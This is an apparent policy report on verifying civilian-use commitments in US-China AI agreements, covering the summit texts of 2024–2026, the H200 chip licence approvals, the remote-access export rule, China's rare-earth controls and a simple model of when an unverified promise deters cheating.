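# Verifying civilian-use commitments in bilateral AI security agreements

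## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

A civilian-use commitment is a promise by a state, company or buyer not to put a technology to military use or pass it on to military users. Governments have asked for such promises for decades when selling nuclear fuel or machine tools abroad, and the United States now asks for them when its companies sell advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). China is the hard case because it is both a large market for AI technology and the main military rival of the United States. The two governments have talked about AI intermittently since 2024, but nothing they have published contains a general promise of civilian use or any means of checking one.

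### The basic terms

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning the same item has civilian and military uses. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists military uses ranging from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to routine back-office work. Much of the software involved is the same kind that civilians use. For example, a model that summarises legal contracts can also summarise intercepted messages without being rebuilt.

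To judge whether a buyer has kept a civilian-use promise, an inspector has to know the item's end location (where it is), end user (who controls it or has access to it) and end use (what it is used for). Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys an H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and installs it in a data centre in Guizhou. The end location is that data centre, the end users are the cloud company and whichever customers rent time on the chip, and the end use this week is training a model to forecast typhoons. Moving the chip to a naval base would change the end location. If a defence institute rented the chip through a subsidiary, only the end user would change. The end use would change if the weather researchers started modelling the airflow over a missile under the same account and contract. Export officials call any unauthorised change of this sort diversion, and each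 type leaves different traces.

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does, such as satellite photographs of a data centre, customs records or a cloud provider's logs. Verification means comparing that information with a commitment and judging whether the other party is keeping it. A government can monitor a rival that has made no commitments, as intelligence agencies do every day, but verification requires a commitment specific enough to check against the evidence.

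Most proposals for checking AI agreements rely on monitoring chips, which are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers queries or labels photographs, and a single job may need only a few chips. Advanced chips are easier to track than finished models. A handful of firms design and make them, each one is expensive, and customs officers can count them, whereas a model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. But a chip carries no mark of its purpose, so an inspector who knows that ten thousand of them are in a hall in Guizhou still has to find out what they are used for.

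### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping put AI on the agenda at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 for the two governments' first dialogue on the subject. Neither government put its arms control officials in charge. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior technology director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

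The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society blames the staffing, saying the delegates were generalists with neither the technical capacity to assess advanced models nor authority over them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also say the Geneva talks stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. Staffing may have been the cause, but a simpler explanation, that the new president had little interest in continuing his predecessor's project, fits the facts about as well.

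The channel led to one statement before it lapsed. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The leaders' joint statement on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. It leaves both militaries free to use AI in the early-warning and intelligence systems that leaders rely on to judge whether an attack is under way, and it includes no procedure for either side to check the other's compliance. On technology sales, the same readout gives only the American position. Biden told Xi that the United States would keep acting to stop others from using advanced American technology against U.S. security,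 and the published text records no promise from Xi in return.

### Beijing, May 2026

Formal contact resumed with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no matching announcement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found only informal confirmation, in remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations with China.

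The scope of the dialogue was unclear. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of it, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models from non-state actors, which puts no limit on what the two governments do themselves. He also expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable.

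The same newsletter collected the views of Chinese scholars, who help shape their government's debate but do not speak for it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and therefore wanted to build on the Lima statement with more detailed red lines. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured mutual exchange on safety incidents and model-testing methods, but warned that China would not submit to technology-review or compliance frameworks drawn up by the United States alone. Cai also objected to using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security matters. An American-designed scheme for inspecting Chinese data centres for military work would largely fit the kind of framework that Cai said China would not accept.

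### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Lonergan recounts that American officials proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges between the two trade teams as candid and constructive.

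The summit produced the most specific text to date. The White House published the American version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, a forum for discussing the technology's risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

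The Chinese State Council published its version the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. They match in substance. Both contain a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, and neither passage mentions military use, chips or inspections. The differences are small but worth knowing:

- The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text has "AI" throughout, including in the name of the dialogue.
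- In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese text they agree on establishing it.
- The next exchange would come "by" November in Washington's version and "in" November in Beijing's.

The disagreement over the name matters little for policy, but it shows that when one government reports an agreed point, the other government's text may not confirm it, even a day later.

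Other Chinese statements from the visit went slightly further. Beijing's readout of the leaders' meeting, quoted by Lonergan, referred to the two countries jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI" and keeping AI under human control. Of the September texts, this comes closest to restricting use, but the readout did not define misuse. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum concerns military contacts in general.

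Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define "incident" for the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for measures such as an international inspectorate.

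### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department. *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a news item from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), records the exchange. Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him saying that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

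Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published the same day, reflects the two leaders' difference in tone.

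A day later, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of this claim from the interview: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

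These are different promises. A drone that picks its own target during a skirmish might break the rule about "any" decision but comply with the rule about "major" operations. Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional forces, but it is also weaker, since it calls for human *involvement* rather than *control*. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is certainly involved but may not be in control.

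Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is also close to what the Chinese side had already published in September, so it is weak evidence of a new military understanding. Until a Chinese text appears, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as one American official's description of a conversation.

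It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, with no public word on who would staff the incident channel. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may itself have been the round. Yonhap had read the September wording that way, and Trump said the two leaders had discussed super intelligence. But Bessent had spoken of comparing testing methods, which sounds like work for specialists rather than presidents.

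### What kind of agreement this is

Dialogues, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements differ in what they require of governments. In a dialogue, officials exchange views, and neither side has to change its behavior. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of an accidental clash. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. An arms control agreement limits what the parties may build, hold or do. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of weapons and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Some binding treaties, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, have no inspectors to check compliance.

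Lonergan classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures. They are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development and have no mechanism for enforcement or verification. The incident channel fits this description well, if it ever operates. The Lima statement and Bessent's Shenzhen account are harder to classify. Both concern what a military may do, which is usually a subject of arms control, but the Lima statement is only a sentence in a readout, and the Shenzhen account so far consists only of remarks on television.

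Observers disagree about whether the dialogue should try to cover civilian use. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, so a promise about the use of imported chips would probably never come up. An analysis from Fudan University predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters, including export controls, because trade negotiators now coordinate them. Asia Society doubts that either government is ready for much, because in both capitals the people with political authority are not the ones who can test advanced models. It forecasts a loose set of technical channels and small confidence-building measures, which would take at least a year or two to assemble. The forecast seems sound for safety talks, but a civilian-use pledge would be harder still, since it would also have to involve export-control and intelligence officials.

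### Where the civilian-use promises are

Existing promises of civilian use are mainly in commercial paperwork. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that regulates dual-use exports. The application names the buyer, the end user and the intended use. The buyer may have to certify that it will keep the chips away from military users, and BIS can attach conditions to the sale, as it does under its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China.

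This paperwork is between companies and the US government, and the Chinese government has signed none of it. If a Chinese cloud firm violates the terms of its certificate, BIS can penalise the firm or the exporter under American law. But the Chinese government has broken no promise to the United States, and American diplomats have no agreed text to cite if they complain about the breach.

The paperwork also doesn't cover smuggled chips, which have no truthful certificate, or chips that China designs and makes itself, which need no American licence. According to Reuters, Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. If orders stay low, few chips will come with a civilian-use promise.

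## How talks affect the flow of chips, models and know-how

Between December 2025 and May 2026, American officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. In November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, they made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad. Both decisions came near a summit, but the timing alone does not show that officials meant the first as a favor to Beijing or the second as a warning.

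Talks can affect technology transfer in several ways. A government can grant licences as its part of a wider bargain, or hold back a planned control to keep a summit running smoothly. Specialists can reveal know-how while comparing safety methods. Negotiators can also exclude export controls from the talks, in which case officials continue to tighten or loosen them for other reasons. Comparing the meetings with the export decisions helps to judge which of these happened.

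| Date | Talks | Export decisions |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | Trump and Xi make a trade deal in South Korea | Each government suspends a new set of controls for a year |
| December 2025–January 2026 | | Trump allows H200 sales; BIS publishes the conditions |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit, 13–15 May | A BIS summary of 11 May lists 879,868 approved chips; on 31 May BIS restates its limits on Chinese firms' overseas units |
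| September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | The two sides agree to extend the truce by two months |
| 9 November 2026 | | Both governments renew their suspensions to 10 January 2027 |
| 16–19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit, 19 November | BIS restricts remote access to chips |
| 24 November 2026 | | China renews a further suspension, to 27 January 2027 |

### One suspension for another

The best evidence that talks change controls is two measures, one American and one Chinese, that neither government is enforcing. In September 2025 BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extends American restrictions on blacklisted companies to the affiliates they own. Without the rule, a blacklisted defence firm may be able to buy chips through an unlisted subsidiary. The following month China announced its widest controls yet on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and missiles.

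Trump and Xi then made their deal in South Korea. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to end its retaliation against American chip makers and to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths. China suspended the October measures and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year.

The United States and China renewed their suspensions on the same day and until the same date, when both were about to lapse (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026; AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The matching dates suggest that the renewals were linked, as does Bessent's earlier statement, in September, that the two sides had agreed to extend their trade truce by two months (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*,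 2026).

This trade directly weakens civilian-use promises. The Affiliates Rule targets military companies that hide behind subsidiaries, and the United States has held it back for more than a year in return for minerals.

A second case of postponement is much less certain. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Bessent then complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported Trump's explanation that Commerce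 Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The president was guessing at a colleague's motives. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal case. Prosecutors sometimes prefer that other agencies leave a suspect alone, so the delay may have been unrelated to diplomacy. Still, Trump evidently found the diplomatic motive plausible in his own administration, and said he understood "both sides of it".

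### The H200 licences

Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, weeks after the South Korean deal. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, cites a report by the technology publication The Information that attributes the decision to intense lobbying by Huang. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of its revenue from the sales. In January, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra conditions.

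On 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals covered 21 licence applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's nearest equivalent, the MI325X.

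AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, gives figures for the best-known buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, and 75,000 for the online retailer and cloud provider Alibaba. The search company Baidu got approval for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

All four companies are on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips approved for China, or just over 30%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing", but he described the chips as already sent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved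 their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A listing does not by itself ban exports to a company. The fair, narrower criticism is that BIS accepted civilian-use assurances from companies that the Pentagon, then or soon afterwards, considered part of China's military effort.

Few of the approved H200s seem to have reached China. In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Even ten companies with that many would together hold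 only about a ninth of the approved total.

The shortage of Chinese orders that Bessent described, as reported by Reuters, is only part of the explanation. Exporters are unlikely to have applied to send 3.4 million chips if they expected no customers. Stanciuc notes that H200s had piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back import approvals, so the weak demand was at least partly the Chinese government's choice. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped selling licensed chips in the H200 family to China.

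There is little evidence that the licences were part of a bargain. The published results of the Beijing summit contain no matching Chinese concession. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told clients that the summit produced few trade results of any kind, and Financial News (2026) reported no specific agreement on rare earths. The summary of approvals is dated 11 May, two days before the summit opened, but the approvals it lists go back to December. Beijing also stopped the chips at the border, which would be unlikely if it had accepted the licences as a favour. Huang's lobbying and the government's 25% share are enough to explain the decision.

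The Information also reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to hurry H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments. If true, this weakens BIS's claim of careful review, but it does not show that the motive was diplomatic. The pressure reportedly came "in recent months", and much of it may therefore have come after the approvals that the committee released. In its defence, the Commerce Department says that the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants.

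### The November rule

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. American controls began with physical shipments and dealt with this kind of access only in part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued two weeks after the Beijing summit, restated a 2023 requirement that exporters obtain a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its office in another country. The requirement does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres owned by others.

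BIS addressed them with an interim final rule, which it released on 16 November and which took effect on 19 November. An interim final rule binds companies at once but remains open to revision, in this case after public comments that close on 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the main provisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- Exporters need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
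- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet certain conditions.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future purchases.

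The first provision also applies when the customer later changes. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for local banks and then rents them to a developer in Beijing, the new arrangement can need its own licence. Tang reports that data centres must also identify the end users of the computing power they provide to Chinese companies.

The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that work as one linked system count together. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

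The threshold covers companies that train large models, but it would miss a defence institute that rented 200 chips to sort satellite photographs with an already trained model. The rule also treats a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile designer the same if both exceed the threshold. It restricts computing power by nationality and quantity, and leaves officials to judge purpose when they review each licence.

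The remote access rule is the best test of whether the United States keeps its controls separate from its talks. Formally, it tries to do so. The two governments' Board of Trade, set up in 2026, deals only with non-sensitive goods, which exclude advanced chips. Washington also went ahead with the rule on the day Trump left for Asia. Yet the same officials handle both subjects. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was leading the trade talks at the time.

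Beijing does not accept the separation of chip controls from the talks. China's commerce ministry said that the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry complained that the rule ran "counter to the common understandings" of the two sides, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If Chinese officials regard chip controls as part of the truce, American officials cannot keep them out of the talks just by leaving them off the agenda.

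Even so, the tightening did not stop the two sides from talking about AI, at least for the first few weeks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days later, and Bessent afterwards described an understanding on military AI. Disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended one of its own suspensions. The timing does not prove that the rule was a bargaining move, because Huang's resignation and pressure from Congress had given the administration strong domestic reasons to act that week.

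### Models, people and technical meetings

Much of what makes a country good at AI falls outside chip licensing. The clearest example is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People can download them without applying for a licence or naming an end user, so the government has no one to ask for a civilian-use commitment.

Developers sometimes ask for civilian-use commitments themselves, with little effect. The American company Meta prohibited military use in the licence for its Llama models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model, and Meta had no practical means of stopping them.

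In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It was the only US control written specifically for models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the package of rules that contained the control. The November rule, which tightened access to chips, formally deleted it. Morrison Foerster lists the deletion among the rule's main changes, but it got little attention compared with the new limits on data centres.

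People also carry know-how. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule covers the transfer of a restricted chip design, but not the general skill of an engineer who has spent five years training large models and then takes a job in Shenzhen. A civilian-use certificate for hardware does not restrict the engineer's work there either.

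Know-how could also spread through technical exchanges between governments, such as the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected. A good test for dangerous abilities may include techniques for drawing them out, and a government that discussed its results frankly would show the other side what a model can do and where its safeguards fail.

The space industry offers a precedent. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral's engineers joined the accident review and shared their findings with the Chinese side. The aim was to make commercial launches safer, but the same knowledge can make a missile more reliable. Loral later paid a civil fine to settle charges that it had broken export law. AI talks have no comparable case yet, since neither government has described any session where specialists exchanged methods. The risk of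 passing on sensitive know-how is probably manageable, because much of the research on model testing is already public and officials can discuss procedures without discussing results. But the risk is greatest in the detailed, expert exchanges that critics of the Geneva talks wanted.

### China's own civilian-use conditions

China asks American buyers for the same kind of promise. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and its export controls on minerals distinguish between civilian and military customers. As of early December 2026 some of them apply and others are in suspension:

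- **In force:** Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.
- **In force:** A notice from 2024 bans the export of dual-use goods to US military users or for military purposes.
- **Suspended to 10 January 2027:** The October 2025 controls cover five more rare earths, along with some processing technology and battery materials. They also reach some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths, as Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) explains.
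- **Suspended to 27 January 2027:** A second clause of the 2024 notice bars, in principle, all sales to the United States of certain goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also requires stricter checks on who buys graphite and why, as Wang sets out in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The October controls would have required case-by-case review of exports for research on AI with potential military uses and, in principle, ruled out licences for foreign military users.

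Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China kept its ban on sales to the American armed forces when it suspended its wider ban on exporting strategic metals to the United States. Beijing was willing to bargain over how much it sold, but it kept the military ban. American policy on the H200 chip was similar, allowing more sales but still banning military use.

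Chinese officials find it as hard as American officials do to verify civilian use. A magnet maker in Ohio can promise that its dysprosium will go into car motors, but an official in Beijing can do little to trace the metal through three suppliers and check whether some ends up in a missile. Each government asks the other country's companies for assurances, but neither has given assurances of its own or offered to let the other inspect.

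The minerals also show how little a summit promise can constrain a government. The White House announced in 2025 that China would effectively eliminate its rare-earth controls, yet the April licensing system was still running in December 2026. US officials complained in September that deliveries had fallen short. Either China did not keep its commitment, or the White House overstated that commitment in its fact sheet.

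### Selling under conditions or refusing

The best argument for selling is that a licence gives the US government information it would not otherwise have. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. If the buyer lies, BIS can cut it off from later shipments. Refusing to sell may push Chinese companies towards smuggled or domestic chips, which no certificate covers. Supporters of sales also hope that Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's hardware will be slower to adopt Chinese alternatives. Nvidia says its approvals are subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes".

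Experience has weakened these arguments. Beijing limited chip purchases in order to build up its own industry, so the hoped-for dependence did not develop. The information is of little use if only a small fraction of the approved chips arrive, and the threat of cutting off supply loses its force against a government that is already restricting imports.

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January that selling Nvidia H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain advanced chips, as Roll Call (2026) reported. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Meeks, the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren objected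 to the sales on legal grounds, citing Congress's stated policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country.

Selling chips under a civilian-use promise can help the Chinese military even if the buyer keeps the promise. Suppose Tencent installs 150,000 H200s and uses them all for games and advertising. It then needs fewer Chinese-made chips, which leaves more for defence institutes. An inspector could watch the H200s constantly and find no breach. But a military that only wants to run finished models needs relatively few chips and can probably get them whatever Washington decides. Refusing to sell therefore makes most sense as a way to slow Chinese AI in general, and is a weak way to keep AI out of Chinese weapons.

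Another problem with trading chips for cooperation is that the two sides' concessions last for different lengths of time. A chip that has reached Guizhou will work for years, and the United States cannot take it back. China's concessions have so far been suspensions of a year and then of two months, which its commerce ministry can end by issuing a notice. Washington could reduce the imbalance by releasing chips in small batches, but only if it could find out what happened to each batch before releasing the next.

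There is also little evidence that China requires chip sales in return for cooperating on AI. In the clearest exchange on record, each side made concessions on export controls in return for similar concessions from the other, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions came days after Washington had tightened access. That is only one episode, however, and China may still retaliate. The wider truce appears to depend on Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. Nobody has shown that the sales led to any restraint in the use of AI, so for now the case for selling has to rest on commercial benefits and on whatever the United States can learn about the buyers.

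## Whether an unverified promise can be trusted

When a Chinese cloud company certifies that it will keep its American chips away from the military, BIS can rely on little besides the company's word and the threat of stopping later shipments. That may be enough, since governments keep many promises that nobody checks. They have also broken some while inspectors were in the country. Whether a government or company keeps its promise depends largely on what it would gain by cheating, how likely it thinks detection is, and what consequences it expects if caught.

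### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose that cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is p. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL. Keeping the promise brings neither the gain nor the loss. A party that weighs only these quantities therefore keeps its promise when the average is zero or less, which is the case when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

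Suppose a company could earn 1 (in any unit) by renting chips to a defence institute, but would lose 4 if BIS found out and cut off its supply. The chance of detection needed to deter it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose instead that a government would gain 1 from a new weapon and expects to lose only 0.25 if exposed, through diplomatic protests and delayed contracts. It will cheat unless it thinks detection is at least 80% likely (1/1.25).

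L is the cheater's loss from punishment minus the value of whatever it gets to keep. A military that trains a targeting model on diverted chips still has the model when the supplier finds out. If the loss from punishment is 1.25 and the model is worth 1, L is 0.25. If the loss from punishment is less than the model's value, L is negative, and even certain detection will not deter cheating.

Breaches of an agreement without inspectors can still be detected through satellites, defectors, customs records and journalists, and the chance of detection grows the longer a breach continues. An outsider with a 5% chance of noticing a breach in any one year has about a 40% chance over ten years, but only about 10% over two. An AI model can be out of date within two years, so a state may not need to hide a breach for longer than that. Inspectors can also miss breaches, and Iraq hid a nuclear weapons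 programme from them before 1991.

### Reputation, reciprocity and costly signals

Few governments treat a promise as a single gamble. A government known for cheating will find later agreements harder to obtain, which adds to L, the loss from being caught, though only if it wants more agreements. Reciprocity also adds to L because the other side may stop keeping its own promise, as in the truce over rare earths and the Affiliates Rule. A civilian-use promise about imported chips binds only the importer, so the supplier has nothing to withdraw under it except further supply. Some governments keep a promise simply because they have little wish to do what it forbids. In that case G, the gain from cheating, is small, and almost any chance of detection is enough to deter them.

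Scholars of international relations usually assume a harsher situation, the prisoner's dilemma, as Slantchev notes in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, a 2006 review of a book by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In this dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither cheated. Cooperation then needs outside support, such as institutions that monitor and enforce it, a dominant power that leads, or a policy of cooperating only as long as the other side does.

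Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, distinguishes trustworthy states, which would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, from untrustworthy states, which would rather exploit it. Since a state cannot tell which kind it faces, two trustworthy states may still arm against each other out of fear. They can avoid this by sending costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state will take and an untrustworthy one usually will not. Kydd's central result is that this works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

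Suppose, for illustration, that Washington thinks it 50% likely that Beijing is trustworthy on some question. Suppose also that a trustworthy government would open a sensitive site to visitors 80% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. If Beijing opens the site, Washington should raise its estimate to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 80%. If Beijing only makes a statement that both kinds of government would make, the estimate should stay at 50%. A statement alone is therefore almost no evidence of trustworthiness, unless the speaker would later face consequences for a false one.

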